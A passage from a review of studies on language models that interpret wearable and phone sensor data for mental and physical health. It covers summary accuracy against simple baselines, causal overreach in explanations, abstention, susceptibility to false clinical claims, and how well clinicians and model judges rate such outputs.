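- It assumes that GPT-4.1 mini treated "not at all" as the absence of a symptom. If it counted those words as a mention, the fixed narrative would score about 0.55, or 0.74 if it also said "not at all" for the last two symptoms.

The fixed narrative does well because everyone in the study had depression and most of the symptoms were common. "Often" is also a safe guess, since it is only one level away from both "sometimes" and "constantly". LENS varies its descriptions, so it gains points when it correctly identifies an unusual patient and loses them when it guesses wrong. It can therefore use the sensor data and still score no higher than a text written without them.

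A clinician who already knows that a patient has depression would learn nothing from the fixed narrative. A score of 0.601 therefore can't show that LENS's narratives are useful. Scoring the fixed text the same way for the same 40 people would give a proper comparison with little extra work.

The average score can also hide the most serious omission, which is failing to report thoughts of self-harm. The fixed narrative never mentions self-harm, so it would miss all of the 8.8% of self-reports with such thoughts and still score about 0.60. The published results for LENS combine all the symptoms, so they don't show how often LENS missed thoughts of self-harm or invented them.

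### The prompts asked for symptoms that no sensor records

The instructions to the comparison models encouraged unsupported statements. The prompt for summaries from text listed 13 subjects to cover, including appetite, self-criticism, thoughts of self-harm, headaches or stomach pain, and recent negative events. None of the sensors measures these. The prompt also limited the model to the data provided, so following both instructions would have meant writing that much of the answer was unknown. The prompt didn't suggest this option and called for a likely severity at the end.

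The prompt for answering single questions from plots required "one clear answer, no alternative scenarios" and prohibited speculation beyond the evidence. When a fast pulse could mean exercise, illness or anxiety, it is hard to give only one answer without speculating.

Only the prompt for single questions from text told the model to say when the data were insufficient, and the scoring gave no credit for doing so. GPT-4.1 mini had to assign every answer a severity from 0 to 3, and it would probably have given "the data cannot show this" a 0, the same as an answer that the symptom was absent. Abstaining would then lose points whenever the patient had the symptom.

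The text prompts also gave the wrong interval between heart rate readings. They described the 1,440 readings as one per minute, which would cover 24 hours, but the readings were ten seconds apart and covered four hours. This error may have lowered the text model's scores.

In one published example, the text model had no sample summaries to copy and described the data, noting 10.02 hours of sleep, limited travel and changing stress levels. It added that the data did not strongly suggest a serious mood problem and recommended further monitoring. The researchers treated this as a formatting failure because it didn't follow the pattern of a PHQ-9 summary, and they supplied examples to correct it. Some of the model's interpretations went too far, such as that ten hours of sleep indicates good rest. But a clinician could check most of its statements against the sensor record, and could not check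 a sentence about guilt that way.

### Safeguards and stated limits

Xu and colleagues do not intend LENS for screening or diagnosis. They want qualified experts to review every narrative because language models can invent details. During the study, they protected participants with continuous clinical oversight and automated alerts for suicidality. The researchers ran the models on local computers, restricted access to trained staff, and warned that location data could enable surveillance.

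An expert reviewer can check "heart rate was high at 3 p.m." against the data, but can check "the patient often felt hopeless" only by asking the patient. If the clinician has to ask anyway, the narrative is most useful as a prompt for questions. The clinicians interviewed by Englhardt and colleagues wanted to use such a tool this way.

The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to other groups, and that four-hour windows can miss a relapse or a response to treatment that develops over months. They tested only models from the Qwen family. They also accept that passive sensing often lacks the context needed to explain a signal.

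### Later systems and simple guesses

Several of the LENS researchers also worked on *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), a later project that did include a simple baseline. *BALMS* tested how well five language models could predict people's ratings of their own mood, stress or anxiety. It supplied the sensor data in four ways, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the models' errors with those from always predicting the average rating.

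| Rating | Error when always predicting the average | Lowest error from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Stress | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Anxiety | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Only 12 of the 120 combinations did better than the average, nine of them for mood and none for anxiety. The strongest model in the test was Claude Haiku 4.5, so current models might do better. The models also had no training on these datasets, unlike LENS.

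In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to determine whether a student's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. Their system uses GPT-5.4 without extra training. Four copies of the model describe changes in sleep, activity, places visited and phone use, with one copy for each area. Another copy combines the descriptions, and a last one estimates the student's new answers to the depression or anxiety questions of the PHQ-4. The model also receives the student's first score.

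| Data and symptom | Always answering "stable" | GPT-5.4, single prompt | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBEM, depression | 45% | 45% | 56% |
| GLOBEM, anxiety | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| College Experience, depression | 40% | 40% | 52% |
| College Experience, anxiety | 35% | 33% | 48% |

With a single prompt, GPT-5.4 scored the same as always answering "stable" on all four published measures in three of the four tests, so it probably gave that answer almost every time. OAK-Mind did better, but its lead on the College Experience test, which had only 40 students, was about five correct answers. Its clearest gain was for depression in the GLOBEM data, where it got about 14 more answers right out of 124.

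The system also writes an explanation at each step, but Ji and colleagues did not test whether these explanations describe the sensor data accurately. It's unclear how much the sensor data contributed to the predictions, because none of the comparison methods used only a student's first score. That score alone gives some idea of the direction of change, since a student who starts at zero cannot improve and unusually high scores tend to fall at the next measurement.

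## Audits of unsupported causes, diagnoses and certainty

People often want to know why their health data looked unusual on a given day, but sensors rarely record the reason. If a language model names a cause without evidence, that is epistemic overreach.

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small language models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in students' lives and scored each explanation for overreach.

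### How the audit worked

The days came from three studies of American college students:

| Dataset | Students | Unusual days | Fullest context available |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | 229 | The student's own calendar, classes and deadlines |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 | Location and the university's calendar |
| College Experience | 150 | 300 | Location and the university's calendar |

The researchers compared each day's activity, sleep or self-reported mood with the same student's recent average:

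z = (day's value − recent average) / standard deviation

A day counted as unusual if z was −1 or lower. For someone who averages seven hours of sleep with a standard deviation of one hour, any night of six hours or less would qualify. If the values follow a bell curve, about one day in six meets this threshold, so many of the "unusual" days may have had no special cause. The prompts still described each of these days as a substantial deviation and asked what might have contributed to it.

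The models received data for the unusual day and the two days before it, with three levels of evidence:

- **Core:** activity, sleep and any mood ratings.
- **Interaction:** the core data plus signals such as phone use, calls and conversation.
- **Context:** all of the above plus location, calendars or deadlines, depending on the dataset.

Each level came with two prompts. The "open" prompt asked for an explanation and included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence. An ordinary user who asks "why did I sleep badly?" gives no such reminders, so everyday answers could overreach more. The "bounded" prompt required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it could not trace to the data, acknowledge gaps and use cautious wording.

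Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano each explained all 829 days under all six combinations of evidence and prompt.

### Scoring an explanation

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The questions fall into five groups:

| Group | Questions | What counts as overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 3 | Naming an unsupported cause, treating things that occurred together as cause and effect, or describing a mechanism that nobody observed |
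| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring a relevant gap, treating a gap as normal behaviour, or assuming unrecorded circumstances |
| Certainty | 3 | Presenting speculation as likely or clear, hedging too little, or drawing a broad conclusion from a few days |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order or at the wrong time, or giving a cause that came after its effect or otherwise doesn't fit the timeline |
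| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a condition, inferring a psychological state, or making the day sound like a serious health problem |

overreach score = questions answered "yes" / 16

For example, suppose that a student usually takes 6,800 steps a day and sleeps 7.1 hours. They sleep 5.2 hours on Wednesday night, take 2,100 steps on Thursday and skip that day's mood question. A model writes:

"Steps fell to 2,100 on Thursday after 5.2 hours of sleep. The short night probably left the student tired and stressed, which explains the low activity."

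Six answers would be "yes":

- The explanation names a cause that the data do not establish.
- It treats a short night followed by a quiet day as cause and effect.
- It describes a mechanism, tiredness and stress, that nobody observed.
- It doesn't mention the missing mood answer.
- It presents speculation as probable.
- It infers a psychological state, stress.

The score is 6 / 16, or 0.375. Five of the six items come from wording in the second sentence, so the score is not a count of false sentences. It also gives every item the same weight, so suggesting that someone has depression adds as much to the score as failing to mention a missing reading.

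### Most overreach involved causes and certainty

The average scores were:

| Dataset | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 42% |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 40% |
| College Experience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 37% |

Explanations under the open prompt averaged 2.2 to 2.7 out of 16 items marked as overreach. These averages don't show how many explanations had no items marked.

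Unsupported causes were the most common problem. Depending on the dataset, the judge answered "yes" to 30–39% of the questions about causes, 23–26% of those about certainty and 17–22% of those about diagnosis. It answered "yes" to only 2–4% of those about missing context, and it found almost no timing errors.

The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a reason for it. For example, when a student's mood rating fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days, GPT-5-nano correctly reported that mood was low compared with the previous days, but it also suggested causes that the data did not support. Its explanation scored 0.438. A reader who checked the explanation against the sensor record could find every number correct and still believe something unsupported about the student.

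GPT-5-nano had the highest scores under the open prompt, from 0.200 to 0.214, and Llama had the lowest, from 0.054 to 0.121. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama stayed closer to the record while the other two wrote fuller narratives. The rubric does not measure usefulness, and a reply that only repeated the readings could score zero, so a low score can mean either a careful explanation or none.

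### More evidence did not reliably help

More data could in principle leave a model with less to guess. The table compares scores under the open prompt with only the core data and with the full context:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.123 → 0.016 | 0.131 → 0.016 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.175 → 0.159 | 0.177 → 0.144 | 0.169 → 0.090 |
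| GPT-5-nano | 0.211 → 0.223 | 0.193 → 0.215 | 0.194 → 0.200 |

GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the full context in all three datasets. Qwen overreached less, and Llama's overreach score fell almost to zero in two of the datasets. The extra evidence may have kept Llama closer to the facts, as the researchers suggest. But a very small model may also struggle with a long input and stop offering explanations, and the scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

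StudentLife had the most personal context, including each student's deadlines, but its average score barely changed as evidence was added. A deadline on Friday makes "academic pressure" a believable reason for a bad night on Wednesday, but it doesn't show that the student was worried about the deadline. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when the data are rich enough to suggest a plausible explanation but too weak to establish it. Connecting a user's calendar to their sleep data could therefore make explanations more convincing without making them better supported.

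### Instructions to stay within the evidence

The bounded prompt reduced overreach, but the size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −46% | −23% | −34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −13% | −18% | −6% |
| GPT-5-nano | −63% | −61% | −59% |

After the largest reductions, GPT-5-nano's explanations still averaged about 1.3 overreach items each. The strict rules also raised Llama's score in three of its nine combinations of dataset and evidence level. Llama's scores in those three were already very low, so increases of 51% to 67% were small in absolute terms. The largest was from 0.023 to 0.038, or about a quarter of one item.

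One of the rules may have undermined the others. It prohibited the model from claiming that X caused Y "unless both X and Y are observed in the data." In the example above, the sensors recorded both the short night and the low step count, so this rule would allow the model to say that one caused the other, a claim the rubric would count as overreach. A clearer rule would be that two events occurring together is not enough to show that one caused the other.

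### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

The bounded prompt also recommended phrases such as "may suggest" and "is consistent with". Cautious wording makes a claim sound less certain but does not add any evidence for it. Three versions of the second sentence in the example show the difference:

| Second sentence | "Yes" answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The short night probably left the student tired and stressed, which explains the low activity." | 6 | 0.375 |
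| "The short night may have left the student tired and stressed, which could explain the low activity." | 5 | 0.313 |
| "The student skipped the mood question, and these data cannot show why they walked less." | 0 | 0 |

The cautious version corrects only the overstated certainty. It still singles out stress, although nothing in the data makes stress more likely than a cold or a rainy afternoon. If the student had rated their stress as high on Thursday, mentioning it would be justified.

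In one explanation under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that it could not conclusively determine why a student had slept for 13.86 hours and hardly moved, but then offered unsupported interpretations. The explanation scored 0.312.

Under the deliberately strict rubric, the judge had to ignore outside knowledge and common sense, so even a well-known link between poor sleep and tiredness could count as overreach if the student's data did not show it. This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation stays within the data. But a system could also tell the user what research has found about people in general, as long as it kept those findings separate from claims about that user.

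### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on Claude's judgement. To test the rubric, two co-authors independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75% of cases. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half items, which is more than the average effect of the bounded prompt (0.052 to 0.070). These figures do not measure how closely Claude agrees with the co-authors. Averaging thousands of scores evens out random disagreement but does not remove a bias that affects every score.

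Another weakness of the comparison between prompts is that each explanation was labeled, in the file Claude received, with the prompt that had produced it. Claude could therefore have scored the bounded explanations more leniently. Hiding the labels would have been a simple precaution.

The study did not test any frontier models, and its participants were all college students. It also could not check whether the explanations were correct, because the datasets do not record why each unusual day happened. The results are good evidence that small models often add unsupported causes, but they do not establish an error rate for the best current models.

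### Tests of whether models decline to answer

A model can avoid overreach by abstaining. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models would do so, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models. In each of 500 multiple-choice medical questions, it replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." The models differed widely in how often they chose this option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

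The test is an imperfect measure of abstention. Removing the right answer from the list leaves the information in the question unchanged, so a model that can produce the correct answer might reasonably reject the option that the information is insufficient. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option.

A developer who adds examples to a prompt to improve a model's answers could also make the model abstain less often. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of medical questions when the prompt contained no examples and on 1% when it contained a few. On altered versions of the questions, the rates were 28% and 10%.

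Models sometimes fill gaps in the data with assumptions about the patient. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, describes a test in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini answered medical questions without the accompanying images. The models invented diagnoses in 18% of cases, based on clinical assumptions about the patient's demographic group. A model told only that a user is a 20-year-old student could similarly guess that the user has exam stress.

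A clear warning about gaps in wearable data can help models avoid unsupported answers. On five unanswerable synthetic questions from Kodathala and colleagues, nine models correctly replied "unknown" in 31 of 45 runs with the pasted record and in 41 of 45 when AskWearables supplied the result and a warning. Incorrect "unknown" replies to answerable questions also rose slightly, from 2 to 11 of 756 runs.

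Some questions can be answered even when data are missing, and *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for assuming otherwise. Suppose a watch recorded 60,000 steps over five days of a week and nothing on the other two. The exact total is unknown, but the daily average must be at least 8,571. The answer to "did I average more than 8,000 steps?" is therefore yes, and a model that replied "unknown" would be too cautious.

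These tests mostly require factual answers, such as a diagnosis or a step total. They don't show whether a model would decline to explain why someone felt tired, and questions of that kind produced overreach in the student data.

### Separating observations from inferences

Some wearable systems already tell their models to base their answers on the evidence. The prompt for the health agent in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* says "You are an AI, not a doctor" and "Ground your responses in the provided data." It also asks for enough detail to be "genuinely helpful and educational", and these aims can conflict when the data contain no explanation. Such general instructions may not be enough, since the student audit still found some claims that went beyond the data under much more detailed rules.

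Another approach is to separate evidence from interpretation as the text is generated. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes a component that identifies the observed evidence, then interprets it, then recommends an action. The component treats wearable measurements as supporting information rather than clinical evidence, and it does not recommend changes to prescribed treatment. Separating the steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the interpretation step could still introduce an unsupported cause.

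Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the separation to the user. For the student in the example, a display could have four parts:

- **Observed:** 5.2 hours of sleep on Wednesday night and 2,100 steps on Thursday, both below the student's usual level.
- **Missing:** Thursday's mood rating.
- **Weakly suggested:** the short night may have contributed to the quiet day, but this happened only once in the three days.
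- **Cannot be concluded:** whether the student felt stressed, tired or unwell.

They also want users to be able to correct an explanation. If the student adds "I was on a train all day", the system has a cause that no sensor recorded.

As a further safeguard, software could check each claim before the user sees it. It could split the text into separate statements and compare any numbers with the record. For a statement about stress, it could look for a matching self-report and, if there was none, delete the statement or turn it into a question, such as "Were you under any stress on Thursday?" Zhu and colleagues propose checks for unsupported causes and diagnoses but have not tested them.

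Such a checker would make mistakes too. The ECG checker described earlier fully confirmed only about two-thirds of cardiologists' original notes, so a strict filter could remove a lot of correct text.

### When the input itself is false

In the student audit, overreach usually began with accurate data. Other experiments test how language models respond when the input contains a falsehood. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review of dementia research, repeats a widely used figure from these experiments, that models elaborate on made-up clinical details "in up to 82% of cases". The review did not produce the figure, and the trade publication Medical Economics (2025) gives it as 83%.

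In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition, and gave them to six models. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%, with an average of 66% under standard settings.

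The 82% rate is therefore the highest in the experiment, not a typical one. Every case also contained a deliberate falsehood, so the result is weak evidence of how often models invent findings when their input is accurate.

A prompt designed to reduce these errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely wording, did not significantly reduce the errors.

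*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, which did worse without a warning, adopting or elaborating on the false detail in 65% of runs. A single protective prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The safety of a product can therefore depend heavily on instructions its users never see.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 10,932 medical questions, with and without a false claim that supported a wrong answer. Adding the claim reduced average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

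Models with more medical knowledge were not always harder to mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy before any attempt to mislead it, 83.5%, but then changed 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and changed 36.1%. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, were especially effective, succeeding 69.5% of the time.

In a second version of the test, the prompt contained a true statement supporting the right answer and false claims supporting all the wrong ones. The share of correct answers that models abandoned fell to 18.7%, and to below 10% for the stronger commercial models. These figures may slightly overstate the problem, because clinical reviewers confirmed that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of the items they checked.

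These experiments did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so current models may be harder to mislead. Hospitals and developers can run similar tests on new models. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researcher Mahmud Omar recommends using his team's dataset of medical misinformation to measure how often a model passes on a lie.

These experiments used medical questions and patient cases, but sensor records can also contain false or misleading information. A vendor's "high stress" label could influence a model the way a false statement from an authority does, although none of these studies tested that. Giving the model the underlying heart rate as well might reduce its reliance on the label.

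Some errors are obvious enough for ordinary software to catch. One GLOBEM record in the student audit listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day and labelled it unusually poor sleep. GPT-5-nano treated the reading as a real anomaly and suggested causes. The rubric had no question about whether the model noticed an impossible value. When AskWearables imports data, it compares each reading with a physically plausible range before a language model can try to explain it.

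## Ratings by clinicians and by automated judges

A simple software check can reject an impossible 25-hour night of sleep, but it cannot measure whether a narrative would help a doctor. Developers therefore ask clinicians to rate the text, or use another language model because it costs less. A favourable rating proves different things depending on what the raters could see.

### Thirteen experts and the LENS narratives

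Xu and colleagues recruited 13 raters through the freelance platform Upwork and online forums for therapists. They were six psychologists, five therapists, a health coach and a researcher. Three were only slightly familiar with the PHQ-9. Each person rated nine narratives, three from LENS and three from each of the two untrained models, which read the data as text or as plots. In total, they rated 117 narratives, 39 per system.

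Beside each narrative, the raters saw a table of the patient's own answers on 12 symptoms. For each symptom, they ticked whether the narrative mentioned it and whether it described the severity accurately. The researchers converted the number of accurate descriptions to a five-step scale:

| Severities described accurately | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Major discrepancy | 1 |
| 3–5 | Substantial discrepancy | 2 |
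| 6–7 | Partial agreement | 3 |
| 8–11 | High agreement | 4 |
| 12 | Complete agreement | 5 |

LENS averaged 2.61, between "substantial discrepancy" and "partial agreement". A narrative at that level gets about five or six of the 12 severities right. The text model averaged 1.53 and the plot model 2.69.

Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the narratives "comprehensive and clinically meaningful". The ratings do support "comprehensive", as LENS averaged 4.23 out of 5 for the number of symptoms mentioned. But a statement about guilt or appetite counted as a mention whether or not it was true, and a narrative limited to what a watch and phone can measure would have scored badly.

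The evidence for "clinically meaningful" is a rating of clinical usefulness from 1 to 5, which the paper reports inconsistently. In the comparison with the text model, LENS scores 3.25 for usefulness and 3.82 for cohesion (how clear and well organised the writing is). The comparison with the plot model reverses these scores. The error is probably in the second comparison, because its test statistics fit the gaps between the systems better if the scores are swapped. LENS's usefulness score would then be 3.25, slightly above the middle of the scale.

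The statistical tests may also overstate how certain the results are. Xu and colleagues say they averaged each rater's scores and compared the systems across 13 raters. But the published test statistic and effect size for accuracy, 6.49 and 1.04, imply (6.49 / 1.04)² ≈ 39 pairs. The analysis therefore seems to have treated all 39 narratives as independent, although each rater scored three of them. LENS's lead over the text model is large enough that it would probably still be significant if the test used 13 pairs. The study found no significant difference between LENS and the plot model, but with so few raters it could easily have missed one.

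The raters had a table of the right answers beside the text. A clinician reading a LENS summary before an appointment would have no such table, so the study does not show that a clinician would notice an error unaided. Even with the table, the experts who tested the survey found it hard to keep track of the symptoms, so the researchers put the narrative and the table on the same screen and added tick boxes. The raters did not receive the sensor data, so their ratings do not measure faithfulness to it.

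### Expert ratings of Google's health models

Belyaeva and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation of PH-LLM, the version of Gemini they trained for sleep and fitness coaching. It used 857 case studies, which came from consenting users in the United States, according to Google Research's *Advancing personal health and wellness insights with AI*. They compared answers from PH-LLM, Gemini Ultra 1.0 and human experts, using scoring rules specific to sleep or fitness.

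An earlier paper, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*, reports no statistically significant difference between PH-LLM and the experts on fitness, but the experts remained better on sleep. Gemini Ultra 1.0 also matched the experts on fitness, without PH-LLM's extra training. Either fitness advice needed no special training, or the scoring rules were too coarse to show the benefit. Matching an expert's average rating does not show that the model made the same number of factual errors.

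In a later Google project, clinicians assessed potential harm as well as quality. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines wearable data, blood tests and written information about the user. Five clinicians compared its health summaries for 30 people with those from an ordinary Gemini model, without knowing which system had written which.

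| Clinicians' judgement | Health agent | Ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 96.4% | 64.2% |
| Clinically significant | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Connects different kinds of data | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| Useful or very useful | 65% | 30% |

The agent was clearly better, and nearly all of its summaries were comprehensive, but about a third fell short of "useful". In the safety review, 15% of the agent's summaries had potential for mild harm and 2% had potential for moderate to severe harm. At those rates, a product with many users would produce a lot of potentially harmful summaries.

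The same project shows that trust can rise without better evidence. In a separate test, 17 ordinary users rated 96.9% of the agent's answers to health questions as trustworthy, compared with 38.7% of the ordinary model's. But they rated the two systems about equally on whether the answers were grounded in the person's data. The agent's citations, which users preferred in 76.9% of comparisons, may explain the difference, because a citation can support a general medical claim without showing that it applies to the user.

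### Cardiologists who could read the signal

Expert review can test more when the experts can read the signal themselves, as cardiologists can with an ECG. In *OpenTSLM* (2025), five cardiologists reviewed 84 explanations that a language model wrote while answering questions about ECGs. At least two reviewed each explanation, and they judged 92.9% of the interpretations correct or partly correct.

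The scores for separate skills were lower. The cardiologists rated the model's use of context, such as the patient's age, positively 85.1% of the time, but its recognition of patterns in the ECG only 65.5% of the time and its clinical reasoning only 62.5%.

On the full test set, the same model answered only 46% of questions correctly. The cardiologists' sample had two examples of each question type, so the model's accuracy on it may have differed. Still, the gap suggests that "correct or partly correct" was a generous category. Some cardiologists gave consistently higher ratings than others, so the choice of reviewers could change the result.

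The explanations may not show how the model reached its answers. To create the training examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o a plot and the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. A model trained on such examples learns to write a convincing justification regardless of what its answer depends on.

### Checking every sentence

One rating for a whole text can hide a single dangerous sentence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check each sentence separately. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations. The researchers repeated this with 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, which produced 450 notes. The review had five steps:

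1. Two doctors compared every sentence in the note with the transcript and marked unsupported ones as invented.
2. They compared every sentence in the transcript with the note and marked missing, clinically relevant ones as omissions.
3. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.
4. A senior clinician settled disagreements.
5. The team graded the possible harm from major errors on a five-level scale from "minor" to "catastrophic", based on how severe the harm could be and how many patients it could affect.

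| | Invented | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of inventions were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. Checking only for false sentences would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

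The type of invention also matters. About 30% of the invented sentences contradicted something said in the consultation, and 10% claimed an unsupported cause. These causal claims resemble the overreach that Zhu and colleagues found in explanations of student data.

Small changes to the procedure had large effects. A revised prompt reduced major inventions from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, but having the model extract a list of facts before writing raised major inventions from 4 to 25. The study tested only one model, now old, and its authors were improving their own product. Its error rates are a poor estimate for other systems, but other researchers can reuse the method.

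### Replacing the transcript with a signal

Sentence-by-sentence review needs changes to work for sensor data. With a transcript, a doctor can mark each sentence as present in a summary or missing from it. A day of heart rate data, at one reading every ten seconds, contains 8,640 numbers, and a summary should mention almost none of them individually. Researchers must therefore first decide which patterns count as events, and the omission rate will depend on that decision.

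Raters also need tools to check claims about sensor data. A doctor can check "no chest pain" by reading a transcript, but checking "resting heart rate rose over the past month" takes a chart and a calculation.

The raters also need the label "cannot be determined from these data". It is the correct label for a note that the patient feels hopeless when the note is based on a watch record, although a transcript can support such a note.

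Finally, the device itself may be wrong, so raters should record separately whether the data support a sentence and whether it is true of the person:

| Sentence | Do the data support it? | Is it true of the person? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sleep averaged 7.2 hours." | Calculate the average and count missing nights | Compare with a sleep laboratory |
| "Heart rate stayed normal all day." | Check every reading and any gaps | Compare with a medical monitor |
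| "The wearer felt low." | Cannot be determined | Ask the wearer |

### How model judges work and how often they agree with experts

Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors. Repeating that for every software update would be too expensive, and many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health studies that did so, two-thirds of them with an OpenAI model.

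Researchers usually give the judge the text, a list of criteria and a scale, such as 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. Some add scored examples or ask the judge to reason before choosing a score. The judge may also receive a reference text or medical guidelines, or it may choose the better of two answers. In 18 of the 134 studies, researchers combined several judgements by voting or averaging.

Some of the studies compared the judge with human experts:

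| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical verdicts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one study, the judge and the experts gave the same verdict 80% of the time, but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Chance agreement rises when most texts deserve the same verdict, so a judge can often agree with experts without being good at finding the exceptions.

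Agreement was lower for mental health, where the criteria are more subjective. It was 73% in one study of counselling, and in another, GPT-4o's scores correlated with experts' scores at only 0.48. Agreement also fell when researchers altered the medical concepts being checked, with Claude Opus 4.6's kappa dropping from 0.78 to 0.24. A judge that performs well on typical text may therefore miss the unusual errors that a safety test is meant to find.

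Experts also disagree with each other, as the two co-authors who scored explanations in the student audit did, and this limits how much agreement any judge can reach. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43). On a hard task, a judge can match human performance and still be unreliable.

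### Known biases

Model judges tend to favour longer answers, the first answer in a pair, and confident or fluent writing. They can also invent faults or misdescribe the text they are scoring. Researchers can reduce some of these problems by swapping the order of the answers, hiding which system wrote them and repeating each judgement. But Chenyu Li and colleagues found that 36 of 49 health studies did not test for bias. Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts, and the rest used a median of only three.

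Judges may also favour text from related models. If the judge and the model that wrote the text lack the same medical knowledge, the judge will approve the other model's mistakes. LENS had this risk in its training data, because one of the three judges that checked Qwen's rewritten summaries was a smaller Qwen model. Using judges from different companies helps, but they may have learned the same errors from similar training text.

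*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that general-purpose detectors of invented statements failed on clinical text, but that detectors trained on clinical examples with controlled errors did better.

### Judges are better at finding a named item than at noticing a gap

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could identify medical chatbot answers that left out important information. They used 540 answers reviewed by clinicians and 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a large medical benchmark. They considered one test circular. In the others, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

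Adding examples and more detailed instructions made the automated judges flag more answers as incomplete, but did not make them better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For example, both called one answer about pregnancy incomplete, but the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

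Automated judges do much better when their task is narrow. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from text and checked whether one model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. It scored at least 0.97 on F1, which combines precision and recall, although only one clinician checked its work. Heydari and colleagues also found close agreement (0.84 on a scale up to 1) between a model judge and ten data scientists who rated plans for analysing health data against six specific criteria.

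For a sensor narrative, software could therefore list the events first, and the judge could then check whether the text describes each one correctly. This would be much more reliable than asking an open question such as "is anything missing?" To measure faithfulness, the judge also needs the sensor data, which LENS's main judge did not receive.

### Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice?

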